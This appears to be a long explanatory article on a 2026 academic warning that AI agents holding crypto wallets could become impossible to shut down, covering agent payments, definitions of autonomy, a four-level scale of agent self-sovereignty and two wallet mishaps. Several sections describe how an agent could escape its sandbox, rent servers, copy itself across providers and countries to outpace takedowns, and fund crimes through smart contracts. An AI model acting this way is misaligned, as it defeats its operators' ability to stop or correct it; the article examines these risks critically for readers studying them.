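# The June 2026 warning that AI agents with crypto access could become unstoppable

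## The June 2026 warning and the background to it

On 8 June 2026 the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic research consortium, published a survey of what artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency can do for each other. One short passage describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", AI agents that nobody can shut down. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal rather than just answer questions. Some agents can already spend cryptocurrency, a form of money that exists as entries on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep and that no single party can normally alter.

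The press reported the passage as a warning that agents with crypto wallets could copy themselves, evade shutdown and destabilise crypto markets. What the researchers wrote is narrower and more tentative. The three claims in the press version are also separate, and one could be true without the others. An agent might earn enough to pay its own bills but be unable to copy itself, or it might copy itself but still depend on a company that can cut it off.

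### The survey and the people behind it

The survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, has 25 authors, and its June version was 155 pages long. Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon University and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech edited it. IC3 dates from 2015 and has thirteen participating universities, including Princeton, ETH Zurich and Bern, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026). Some authors work for companies that build crypto infrastructure, such as Flashbots, Offchain Labs and Ava Labs. IC3 presented the work at ETHConf, a conference on the Ethereum blockchain, and released version 1.1 on 21 August 2026.

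In the announcement on the University of Bern's website, Fanti explains that the volume of papers and industry material had become hard to make sense of, and that the group wanted to summarise current knowledge and identify the gaps in it. Juels describes crypto as "hard" technology, whose programs enforce unambiguous results, and AI as "soft", because nobody fully understands the models. He says that combining the two naively "can be like soldering Jell-O". One long chapter of the paper covers the uses of AI for crypto, such as fraud detection, bug-hunting and trading. Another covers the uses of crypto for AI, including payments between agents and proofs that a model ran as promised. A short last chapter corrects five popular half-truths. Overall, the paper describes the two fields as "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration".

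Unstoppable agents take up only one subsection of the paper, C-2.3.6, and a line in its executive summary. The subsection's three paragraphs in turn introduce the term, review how close current models come, and list possible harms. It also includes a research question about how anyone could detect and shut down such agents on infrastructure where no single party has the authority or ability to step in. The researchers don't answer this question, and they give no probability or date for the danger.

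The researchers give much more space to a different hazard, the "rogue" smart contract. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by its own rules, and a rogue one offers a bounty for a crime. In the researchers' example, the bounty is for vandalising the Washington Monument. The culprit gives the contract a sealed note that reads "Red Balloon", flies a giant red balloon from the monument, then unseals the note. A language model checks whether news reports mention a red balloon, and if they do, the contract pays. The researchers do propose countermeasures for this scheme, such as having the services that connect AI models to blockchains refuse suspicious requests.

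The Bern announcement lists two risks, collusion between automated trading systems and unfair advantages for insiders, but its key findings do not mention unstoppable agents. Still, others shared the editor's concern about such agents. A year earlier, Marino and Juels (2025) argued in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that this access could open "formidable" new routes to harm, and called for technical research to prevent them.

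The people involved have commercial ties. IC3's industry and foundation partners supported the survey. Juels is also chief scientist of Chainlink Labs, whose software feeds outside data such as prices into blockchains, and he co-wrote Chainlink's white paper in 2017. According to the acknowledgements, a university research programme of Ripple, a crypto company, also supported his work. These ties matter most for the chapters that recommend data feeds and sealed hardware for AI, where the examples include Chainlink products. They matter less for C-2.3.6, because it recommends nothing that anyone sells and a group with crypto backers had, if anything, a reason to leave it out.

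### What the press made of it

Days before the survey came out, the crypto token Zcash lost roughly half its value within 24 hours, CoinGeek reported, after a security researcher used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to find a flaw in its code. The flaw would have let an attacker create unlimited Zcash. The developers had repaired it before disclosing it, but many holders sold anyway. Around the same time, Manuel Aráoz, co-founder of the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin, was advising people to keep their money out of automated crypto finance, arguing that coding agents had become superhuman at finding such flaws.

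Cointelegraph, a crypto news site, reported the survey as a warning about unstoppable agents. Its account combines three parts of the work that are separate in the original. The first is the passage itself. The second is a finding that profit-seeking AI traders can collude without communicating, which comes from a different chapter's discussion of algorithms that invest a community's pooled money. Those algorithms have creators and hosts, and much of the discussion concerns how these insiders might exploit them. The third is a set of guardrails, such as spending caps and circuit breakers (rules that automatically suspend an agent's permissions when its behaviour looks abnormal). The researchers propose these in the subsection just before C-2.3.6, for ordinary agents that provide a service or act on somebody's behalf. Combining the three parts wrongly suggests both that IC3 had found a threat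 to markets from unstoppable agents and that it had a remedy.

The Cointelegraph report also refers to "unpredictable demand and liquidity dynamics", liquidity being the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price. The passage on unstoppable agents in version 1.1 does not mention demand, liquidity or markets. The harms it describes are the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws, and the damage an agent might do in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The phrase is also absent from the survey's discussions of trading algorithms, guardrails and liability. The closest idea appears in a remark about whole economies of agents, where the researchers note that AI models tend to fail in similar ways, so many agents might go wrong at once. That concern is about large numbers of ordinary agents, which their owners could still switch off. It is unclear whether the phrase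 was in the June text and removed in August, or began as a journalist's gloss. Either way, it is poor evidence that IC3 expects unstoppable agents to upset markets.

Other outlets took nearly the opposite message from the same 155-page survey. AMBCrypto said it tries to separate practical work from hype about "AI coins". Crypto Valley Journal counted three industry promises that the researchers reject, the first being that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. CoinGeek wrote that crypto boosters who believe this are dreaming, though its article ends by promoting "enterprise blockchain", so it is hardly neutral about rival products. Gizmodo's *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI* emphasizes that crypto has "limited utility" for AI's problems with payments and trust, and gives half a sentence to unpredictable autonomous agents.

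Both readings have a basis in the text. In the chapter on half-truths, the researchers write that "automation should not be confused with autonomy". A wallet lets the agents people use now pay without asking permission each time, but the people who run the servers can still turn them off. The passage on unstoppable agents concerns an agent that someone has built to persist, or that has escaped from the people running it. One can believe that most talk of autonomous crypto agents is marketing and still take that possibility seriously. Another IC3 paper, covering more than 1,900 projects, offers some support for the marketing view. It found no clear evidence on most AI-agent crypto platforms that the agents trade autonomously, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*.

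### How an AI agent pays for something

Suppose a small importer asks an agent whether a storm will delay a container ship. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. The model can only produce text, so when it writes a command to fetch a marine forecast, the harness sends the request over the internet. The company with the best forecast charges two cents per request.

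The fee on a card payment would usually exceed two cents, and the forecast company would probably want the importer to open an account first. The designers of the web foresaw this problem. HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange pages, has included the code 402, "Payment Required", since its early days, but hardly anyone used it. According to the IC3 researchers, people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents, and the web came to rely on advertising instead. Small decisions are no burden to a program, which helps explain why the idea of small payments has come back.

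It came back as x402, an open standard that the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched in May 2025. To use it, the importer's agent needs money at a blockchain address, which works much like an account number, and the matching private key, a secret number that authorises payments from that address. Whoever holds the key controls the money, and nothing on the blockchain shows whether that is a person, a company or a program. A crypto wallet is software that holds private keys and signs payments with them, but it contains no coins. Owning twenty dollars' worth of crypto means holding the key to an address that has twenty dollars against it in the shared record.

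The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The harness sends an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The server returns code 402 with payment instructions: how much, in what currency, on which blockchain and to which address.
3. The wallet uses the private key to sign a payment of two cents to that address.
4. The harness repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
5. The payment settles on the blockchain, and the server sends the forecast.

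Agents normally pay in a stablecoin, a crypto token pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Bitcoin is poorly suited to these payments because its price can change between the quote and the payment. So far, agents have mostly used USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle. CoinGeek points out that Coinbase, where x402 began, earns a significant share of its revenue from USDC.

On most blockchains USDC is itself a smart contract, essentially a program that keeps a table of addresses and balances. When a signed payment arrives, the program checks the signature, subtracts two cents from the balance of the importer's agent and adds them to the forecast company's. Nobody at Circle reviews the transfer, although Circle can freeze tokens and does so when the authorities ask.

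Every transaction on a blockchain carries a fee, which the sender normally pays in that blockchain's own currency, so an agent with only USDC could not pay it. The x402 standard gets round this with a technique called EIP-3009. The wallet signs a permission to move a stated sum to a stated address within a stated time, and a third party submits the permission to the blockchain and pays the fee. According to Crypto Valley Journal, a USDC payment becomes final, meaning that nobody can reverse it, in about two seconds on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase built, and in about 400 milliseconds on Solana, another blockchain. A bank or card company can often undo a fraudulent charge, but if someone tricks the importer's agent into paying the wrong address, the importer loses the money.

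Google, Visa, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Circle and Anthropic back the standard as members of the x402 Foundation, which dates from September 2025. Their backing does not show that the standard is widely used, however. According to Gizmodo, the IC3 researchers wrote that "crypto lacks significant traction in the payments sector" and asked its advocates to show that agent payments are useful, not merely feasible.

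Agents do not need a blockchain to make payments either. In May 2026 the stockbroker Robinhood opened its trading platform to customers' own AI agents, initially only for trading shares, and a customer can give the agent a separate account with limited funds. In June Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines, which lets agents pay one another by card as well as in stablecoins. Crypto differs mainly in that it works outside banking hours, no bank can refuse the payment, and an agent can send or receive money without an identity check of its own.

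The crypto products on sale in mid-2026 give some of that freedom back. Base MCP, a Coinbase tool, lets a language model prepare transactions on Base, but the user must confirm them through a link before any money moves. Coinbase for Agents connects a model to the user's exchange account and lets it trade within limits the user sets. The MetaMask Agent Wallet, which opened to 200 early users in June, goes furthest. The user, rather than a company, keeps the private keys, and the agent can trade on its own, subject to a daily spending limit and a list of approved destinations.

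The importer's case is typical of these arrangements. He bought the USDC on an exchange that had checked his identity, moved twenty dollars of it to the agent's address and set a limit on how much the agent could spend in a day. The agent could then buy forecasts all night without his approval. He could stop it at any time by switching off the computer it ran on, even if the wallet still held money.

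## What "unstoppable" means for an AI agent

The importer could stop his agent by switching off one computer, however much money its wallet held. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (IC3 researchers Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines unstoppable autonomous agents, or UAAs, as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down", and describes two ways one could arise. Somebody might deliberately deploy an agent to keep running by itself, perhaps with malicious intent. Or an ordinary service agent might escape its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and copy itself.

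Under this definition, UAAs don't need crypto wallets, though they "may be additionally equipped" with them, along with social media accounts and other tools. Whether an agent qualifies depends on whether anyone can shut it down, not on how much money it has. An agent with no money could qualify if, for example, it was running on computers it had broken into and nobody could shut it down. The headlines, however, presented the wallet as the cause of the danger.

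Allen and colleagues do not specify who must be unable to shut the agent down, for how long, or despite how much effort and expense. But their research question asks how to shut such agents down where no single party can intervene. That makes sense only if "cannot" means roughly that nobody can do it alone with the means now available, because the literal definition would rule out any shutdown mechanism.

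### Why a wallet is not enough

Misconception D.3, in the survey's chapter on half-truths, is the claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues trace the mistake to the different meanings of "autonomous" in AI and blockchain. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of following fixed rules. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous, even though it only follows fixed rules, because it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown. The survey calls this execution autonomy.

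Today's agents have considerable intelligence autonomy. The importer's agent could work out for itself which forecast was worth two cents. But it had no execution autonomy, because it stopped when its computer stopped. A wallet gives an agent automation, meaning that it can pay and trade without a person approving each step. It adds neither kind of autonomy, because it does not improve the model's reasoning or protect the machine the agent runs on. Conventional financial companies can also offer this automation, and some do. Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone* reported the distinction between automation and autonomy as one of several limits on what crypto can do for AI.

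D.3 narrows the warning about UAAs by ruling out its crudest version, in which someone loses control of an agent just by giving it crypto. D.3 is still consistent with the warning, which doesn't include the claim that a wallet alone makes an agent unstoppable.

D.3 is also less reassuring than it looks. Allen and colleagues argue there that operators "may still shut down the models or infrastructure they rely on", which holds as long as the operator controls every machine the agent uses. But an agent with funds might rent a second server from a company that accepts crypto and install a copy of itself there. Switching off the first server would then leave the second one running. The wallet would still have provided only automation, but an agent can automate buying computing power. Allen and colleagues don't pursue this possibility in D.3, though it is the obvious way for the agents they describe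 there to become the ones they warn about.

Allen and colleagues conclude that running AI directly on a blockchain is not economically feasible, although an agent that ran there would inherit the execution autonomy of a smart contract. Every computer that validates a blockchain's transactions repeats every calculation, so computing there can be several orders of magnitude more expensive than in a cloud data centre. The language model therefore has to run on ordinary hardware, which somebody owns, while the blockchain holds the agent's money and any contracts it has created.

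This division also explains an apparent disagreement between the survey and the earlier paper by Marino and Juels, which lists "Autonomy" among the new dangers of giving agents crypto. They imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the operator later switches the agent off, the contract stays on the blockchain and may go on taking money from new victims. In the survey's terms, only the contract has execution autonomy. Marino and Juels also consider agents that would themselves be hard to disable, but that protection would come from running on a decentralised network of machines, not from having a wallet.

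### Four levels of independence

The UAA definition names an outcome and leaves open how an agent would get there. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, work from the other direction and list the abilities an agent would need. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can obtain and allocate the resources to keep itself running, and can plan and act online without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

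- **Operational independence.** It performs tasks, including running programs and using online services, without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy.** It acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to sustain itself, with no fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure.
- **Adaptive capability.** It changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when circumstances change.

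Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree, with four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts, computing and money from a human sponsor | The sponsor stops the program or revokes its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold its own funds and earn at least what it costs to run | Somebody shuts down its server or closes its hosting account, whatever its balance |
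| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines and transfer its keys, memory and instructions to them | Takedowns that outpace the new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change, test and replace its own strategies, tools and code as well | No specific weak point; the agent shifts tactics in response to countermeasures |

The importer's agent is at Level 1. If it sold shipping advice and covered its own bills, it would reach Level 2, but it would be hardly any harder to stop. A hosting company can close a rich agent's account as quickly as a poor one's. An agent becomes much harder to stop at Level 3. Qu and colleagues write that at this level it becomes a "lineage" of coordinated copies instead of a single deployment, and treats any one machine as disposable. Ending one copy leaves the others running.

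Even at the top of Qu and colleagues' scale, persistence only makes shutdown "by any single actor practically difficult", not impossible, and several actors together might still succeed. This is weaker than the UAA definition taken literally. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, partly because it is hard for an agent to earn more than it costs to run, but they call such agents a near-term possibility. They argue that cloud companies and governments can make these agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent could spread itself over several providers and countries.

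The two definitions overlap but aren't the same. A Level 2 agent covers its own expenses, but one company can shut it down, so it isn't a UAA. If a wealthy enthusiast paid the bills of an agent with copies in twenty countries, and nobody could track down all the copies, the agent would be a UAA but not self-sovereign, because it would depend on a sponsor.

Neither definition requires an agent to want to survive. Qu and colleagues assume that language models are not self-conscious and that the agent keeps the top-level goals its developer gave it. If the developer asks for steady revenue and each new copy brings in more, the agent would copy itself to carry out those instructions. The developer could also ask for long-term survival directly.

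### Unstoppable by whom?

An "unstoppable" agent can mean one that its owner can't control, one that no single party can stop, or one that people couldn't stop even by acting together. Reports of "unstoppable" agents tend to shift from the mildest of these claims to the strongest.

A trading bot with a crypto wallet on a rented server is not unstoppable. Either the owner or the hosting company can log in and stop it. If the owner loses the password, they lose control of the bot, but the company can still close the account. Any money stays at the bot's blockchain address and may be very hard to seize without the private key, which is probably why people describe the bot itself as hard to stop.

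The owner might also die. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this case through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. The paper is speculative design, so it illustrates a problem but isn't evidence that the problem will occur. Hu and Fangting point out that nothing on a blockchain distinguishes a dead owner from a sleeping one. Payments from the wallet continue, and nobody is left to notice if the agent's behaviour drifts. But the owner was only one of the people who could have stopped the agent, and the company that runs the server has the same powers as before. If the owner was paying for the server by card, the agent will probably keep running until the card stops working.

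Hu and Fangting also write that an agent on a blockchain cannot die but "can only go bankrupt", because anyone could refill its wallet decades later and revive it. This claim is too strong for an agent built on a language model. The money would remain available as long as the blockchain lasted, but someone would also need to have kept the program and the model, and to find a machine to run them. Any software with a backup can be restarted in this way, so the possibility of a restart is not enough to make an agent unstoppable.

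Sealed hardware poses a harder problem. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another work of speculative design, claims that AI agents already run on TEE-secured blockchains "with no human able to reach in and stop them". Its example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts and pay for their own computing.

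An agent that its developer can't access can still be stopped, however. According to Allen and colleagues, a TEE has two main properties. Isolation prevents other software on the machine, including the operating system, from inspecting the program or tampering with it. Remote attestation gives outsiders signed evidence of which code produced a result. A developer who seals an agent inside a TEE and keeps no means of access therefore can't rewrite its instructions or extract its private keys. But neither property guarantees a power supply, and whoever has the machine can unplug it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends TEEs for independent agents but also says that without computing power and energy an agent "cannot execute or persist".

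Trusted execution environments (TEEs) aren't perfectly secure. Allen and colleagues explain that engineers designed them to withstand hostile software, and that newer versions have tended to give up resistance to physical attack in return for speed. Someone with physical access to the machine might therefore be able to break in.

A better argument for the sealed agent relies on where it could run. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* pairs TEEs with networks where many independent owners sell computing time to anyone who pays, without requiring an account or a company's approval. If one seller shuts the agent down, it can survive if it can restart on another seller's machine. But it would then survive through the Level 3 ability to move and copy itself, while the seal protects only its secrets. It also matters whether the network really has nobody in charge, since Allen and colleagues warn that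 many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only".

A smart contract with no AI in it has the execution autonomy that the sealed agent lacks. Generally no one person can delete it, not even its author. But it is hardly an agent, because it follows fixed rules and acts only when someone sends it a transaction. People can also still stop a contract by acting together. In 2016 an attacker exploited The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Hu and Fangting note that halting The DAO took a contested "hard fork", a change to the whole network's rules that participants had to adopt together. Marino and Juels mention a less drastic remedy, "escape hatches" that a contract's author can build in beforehand.

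A botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, needs neither a wallet nor a language model. It runs on stolen computing power, so nobody can shut it down by cutting off its funding. Cleaning one infected computer makes almost no difference to the rest. However, the criminal can usually order the whole network to stop. The developer of a sealed agent cannot command it, but whoever controls its power supply can shut it down. Qu and colleagues cite botnets as a precedent for software that looked marginal at first and had lasting effects. Botnets also show that software can persist without money, which press accounts of agents with wallets did not mention.

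An agent that copies itself need not be out of its owner's control either. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the finances. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep what it earns. All the copies could share one wallet that the developer can empty, and emptying it would make it harder for them to keep running and copying themselves. Or each copy could keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into a shared one. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements with a shared wallet to appear first, because both pay the developer. If so, many early copying agents will have an owner who profits from them and who, if all the copies share one wallet, could cut off their funds.

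Whether an agent is unstoppable in practice depends partly on how much harm it does, because people may be able to stop it only by disrupting many others. For example, its copies might run among thousands of legitimate customers at a dozen hosting companies, where the only sure remedy is to suspend all of those customers. Nobody would do that to stop an agent that posts spam, but they might if it were attacking hospitals. The fork over The DAO shows that a community will accept a very disruptive remedy when enough is at stake. A fairly harmless agent might run for years because nobody thinks stopping it is worth the trouble.

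The agent in each of these cases could still be stopped, and neither paper shows that an agent no one could stop is possible. The most useful meaning of "unstoppable" is that no single party can end the agent without sacrificing more than that party is willing to. This meaning fits the survey's research question and Qu and colleagues' definition of persistence. It is still a serious claim, because hosting companies, courts and police forces mostly act one at a time and within their own borders.

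### The warning as an argument

Neither the survey nor the press coverage sets the warning out step by step. The version that makes crypto central can be reconstructed as five premises:

1. An agent can hold and spend money without anyone's permission.
2. It can earn enough to pay for its own running.
3. It can copy itself to machines that its operator does not control.
4. Somebody releases such an agent deliberately, or one escapes.
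5. Its copies spread faster than anyone takes them down.

If all five premises hold, there will be an agent that pays for its own operation and that no single party can easily shut down. The first three premises concern what an agent can do, and experiments and existing products provide direct evidence about them. The fourth requires someone to make a decision or a mistake. The fifth depends as much on the people trying to stop the agent as on the agent itself, so testing a model alone could not establish it.

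The argument could fail at any step, but its five premises are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the danger. A more capable model would probably earn more, copy itself more reliably and evade takedowns better, so the second, third and fifth premises would tend to become true together. The fourth is linked to the others too, since more people would have a reason to release an agent that could support itself. If each premise had an even chance, all five would hold about 3% of the time if they were independent, and more often if they tended to be true together.

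The first two premises are also replaceable. An agent running on stolen computers or funded by a sponsor would need neither a wallet nor an income. If agents could not earn enough to support themselves, the self-supporting agent in the headlines would not be possible, but the survey's broader definition would still cover one that spread across hijacked computers like a botnet. The third and fifth premises are harder to do without, because if an agent stays on one machine, whoever controls that machine can shut it down.

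None of the five premises is about markets. The conclusion that agents that keep running could make crypto prices unstable needs a further premise that these agents control enough money, or trade similarly enough, to move those prices.

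## What a crypto wallet lets an agent do

The warning's first premise, that an agent can hold and spend money without anyone's permission, is true as far as the technology goes. A program can generate a private key in a fraction of a second, and it needs only that key to receive and spend crypto. It is harder to say how much this matters, because an agent can already do plenty of damage with a bank account and a payment card.

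In a position paper published in July 2025 and revised in 2026, Marino and Juels make the fullest case that giving an agent a crypto wallet matters a lot. They reason from how blockchains work and illustrate each step with an imagined agent that sets up a pyramid scheme.

### Four properties and three harms

Marino and Juels argue that four properties of blockchains make them dangerous when an agent uses them. Blockchains are sovereign, so no single bank, company or government can ordinarily block a transaction or remove a smart contract. They are immutable, so nobody can normally undo a payment or delete a contract. They are pseudonymous, because the record shows addresses instead of names and doesn't reveal whether a user is a person or a machine. They also allow trustless transactions, in which two strangers can do business because a smart contract holds the money and releases it automatically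 when the seller delivers.

Sovereignty and immutability lead to a harm that Marino and Juels call autonomy, in which an agent does damage that others can't easily prevent or reverse. The name is a little misleading, since a wallet gives the agent only automation. Some of the damage would be direct, such as fraud or price manipulation. Other conduct would look harmless at first. For example, an agent might trade crypto legally, then spend the profits on computers from which to launch attacks, and nobody would have a reason to intervene until that last step.

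In the pyramid-scheme example, the contract pays earlier members with later members' money, and can keep doing so after the agent has stopped. While the agent is running, it can use the proceeds for something else. This is the best-supported part of the argument, because people have already built such contracts. Marino and Juels cite Forsage, a pyramid scheme that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. But a contract can't recruit anyone. A pyramid scheme collapses without new members, and finding them takes websites, social media accounts and promoters, all of which the authorities can reach in the usual ways. Marino and Juels also cite a case, reported by the New Zealand Herald in 2024, in which a scammer was convicted over Lion's Share, a $1.7 million crypto pyramid scheme. An agent could do the recruiting itself, but only while it was running.

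Pseudonymity leads to the harm of anonymity. An investigator who found the agent's pyramid scheme would see which address published the contract, but not that an agent controlled it or where the agent was running. That could make it hard to shut the agent down before it published more schemes. Marino and Juels also warn that if nobody can tell agents' transactions from people's, nobody can count the agents running scams, which makes it hard to know how strong the countermeasures should be.

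Pseudonymity protects an agent less than this suggests, however. A blockchain conceals names but publishes every payment, and some of the payments an agent has to make are revealing. If it rents a server with crypto, the hosting company knows which machine the payment was for. An investigator might be able to follow the money from the scam to the machine if the company cooperates and the agent hasn't used a tumbler, a service that mixes many people's crypto to hide where it came from.

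The remaining property, trustless transactions, leads to automaticity, which makes it easier for an agent to hire help. Criminals tend not to trust one another and can't sue when a deal goes wrong, but a contract that guarantees payment solves much of that problem. In the last stage of the example, the agent uses its proceeds to fund a contract that offers a reward for a violent crime and could pay out long after someone had shut the agent down. The agent could also buy from innocent suppliers, such as a computing company that doesn't realise its customer is an agent. But a contract can pay automatically only if it can check that the seller has delivered. For many everyday purchases, including the two-cent weather forecast, the seller asks for payment in advance, so neither side needs a special contract.

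Marino and Juels also list capabilities that AI safety researchers regard as dangerous, including self-replication, hacking and political manipulation, and explain how crypto could help with each. In nearly every case the agent buys something, such as virtual machines for its copies, stolen passwords for hacking, or the services of a disinformation firm. Any money would buy these things from a seller willing to take it, but crypto lets a buyer with no legal identity pay a seller who doesn't ask for one. Marino and Juels also call access to crypto "virtually synonymous" with the ability to gain resources. That goes too far, because a wallet lets an agent keep and spend money, but the agent still has to get the money from somewhere.

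Most agents with wallets today have much less freedom than the one in the example, since they work within preset limits and pay in stablecoins that the issuer can often freeze. An agent that could choose its own currency might save in Bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 leading language models open-ended decisions about money across 9,000 scenarios, without suggesting a currency. For payments, 53% chose stablecoins, but as a long-term store of value, 79% chose Bitcoin. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real money, and the institute has an interest in the result. Still, an agent that saved in Bitcoin and converted small sums to stablecoins as needed would lose little if the issuer froze them.

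### The same mistake from a bank account and from a wallet

Suppose a woman in the United States asks her agent to rent a holiday flat, and the agent pays a $2,000 deposit to a fraudster with a convincing website. The agent might have paid from her bank account, using login details she had given it, or from a self-held crypto wallet, whose keys no company holds.

| Stage | Bank account | Self-held wallet |
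|---|---|---|
| Opening it | The bank checks her identity | Anyone, or any program, can generate a key |
| Before the money leaves | The bank can delay or refuse a suspicious payment | Only limits that she set up in advance can stop it |
| Who can see the payment | The banks can see the account holders' details; the public sees nothing | On most blockchains, anyone can see the sum and both addresses, but no names |
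| The next few hours | Her bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money | There is no receiving bank to ask, though a stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens |
| The following weeks | She can dispute the payment with her bank | She depends on the fraudster returning the money, or on the police finding him |

Wu writes that once an agent has sent money on a blockchain, "there is no undo button". Banks can freeze money after a transfer, but the attempt often fails. When victims report fraudulent transfers within the United States, an FBI team contacts the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, this froze $507 million of the $833 million lost in the cases the team handled in 2025, or 61%. Those 3,574 cases averaged about $233,000 each and had to meet the team's criteria, so the woman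 couldn't count on the same chance of having her $2,000 frozen. Victims still had to get the money back after it was frozen.

The law also protects her less than she might expect. If a thief had stolen her login details and emptied the account, US rules would limit her loss to $50 if she reported it within two days of discovering it, and to $500 if she did so within 60 days. But she gave the agent her details herself, and Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes it as largely settled that a customer who does this is responsible for the payments the agent makes, even if it exceeds its instructions. The exceptions are if she had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, or if the bank broke its own security procedures.

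The banks' own trade association, the Consumer Bankers Association, however, treats the question as open in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). The doubt concerns an exception for customers who give someone else an "access device", which Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* describes as a card, code or other means of getting into the account. It is unclear whether connecting an AI agent counts as giving someone an access device, or who would pay if a hacker took control of the agent.

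A credit card would probably serve her better. The same doubt about authorisation applies, but she can dispute a purchase that never arrived, and Goodwin notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss. A business has less protection than she does. If its bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith, a payment order generally binds the business even if nobody there authorised it. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain whether the consumer rules apply to crypto payments.

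A bank account is therefore safer than a wallet if the agent makes a single mistaken payment, though still not safe. The difference is greater if the agent keeps misbehaving. The woman can tell her bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions, but nobody can cancel a private key. With a wallet, she has to move the remaining money to a new address before the agent spends it, and she can't do that if only the agent has the key. An account at a crypto exchange is in between, because the exchange holds the keys and can block a withdrawal but can't recall one that has already gone through.

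### Two agents that lost their money

The two best-known mishaps involved agents whose operators were still in charge. On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI engineer, launched an agent called Lobstar Wilde with a wallet containing $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He also gave it a social media account and, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in its honour and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of LOBSTAR, along with an insult, to people who begged from it online.

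Two days after the launch, a user calling himself treasure David asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, saying his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but instead sent its entire holding of more than 50 million tokens, with a market value of about $441,000.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's previous session had crashed because one of its tool names exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read the old conversations. From these it picked up its habit of tipping beggars, but not that it already owned 5% of all LOBSTAR. It bought $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

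The man asked for SOL, but the agent sent LOBSTAR, whose price then rose 32% in a day, Godbole (2026) reported in CoinDesk's *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*. The headline sum of $450,000 is misleading, since the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. The agent had received nearly all of the tokens for nothing. It earned a fee on every LOBSTAR trade, and the publicity brought a lot of trading, so by the end of the weekend its wallet held more than $300,000.

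That outcome made some people suspect a stunt. Godbole quotes a user who noticed that the recipient had passed the proceeds to another wallet that already held $50,000. The agent's transfer is on the public record, but Pash is the only source for the explanation. If he is right, the incident shows how immutability can make a payment caused by a trivial software fault permanent, but it doesn't show an agent beyond control, since Pash could restart it whenever he liked. Some crypto wallets for agents already offer spending limits, which would have stopped a payment nearly 1,500 times larger than intended.

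The other agent, AIXBT, posts commentary on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025 it lost about 55 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), published the same day, reports that the agent sent the ether after two "malicious replies". But its maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said that someone had broken into the dashboard used to run it, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The Block mentioned injected commands only as a possibility, and no detailed technical explanation was available at that point. This account is less clear-cut than the headline of one source that Marino and Juels cite, which says that the money vanished "just because of two messages", as if a stranger had talked the agent into paying.

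The two explanations may be compatible. An intruder with access to the dashboard could have sent the agent instructions that seemed to come from its operators. If so, the weak point was ordinary account security, and the thief didn't have to outwit the AI. Because the maintainers still controlled the system, they were able to pause the dashboard, switch servers and move to new keys.

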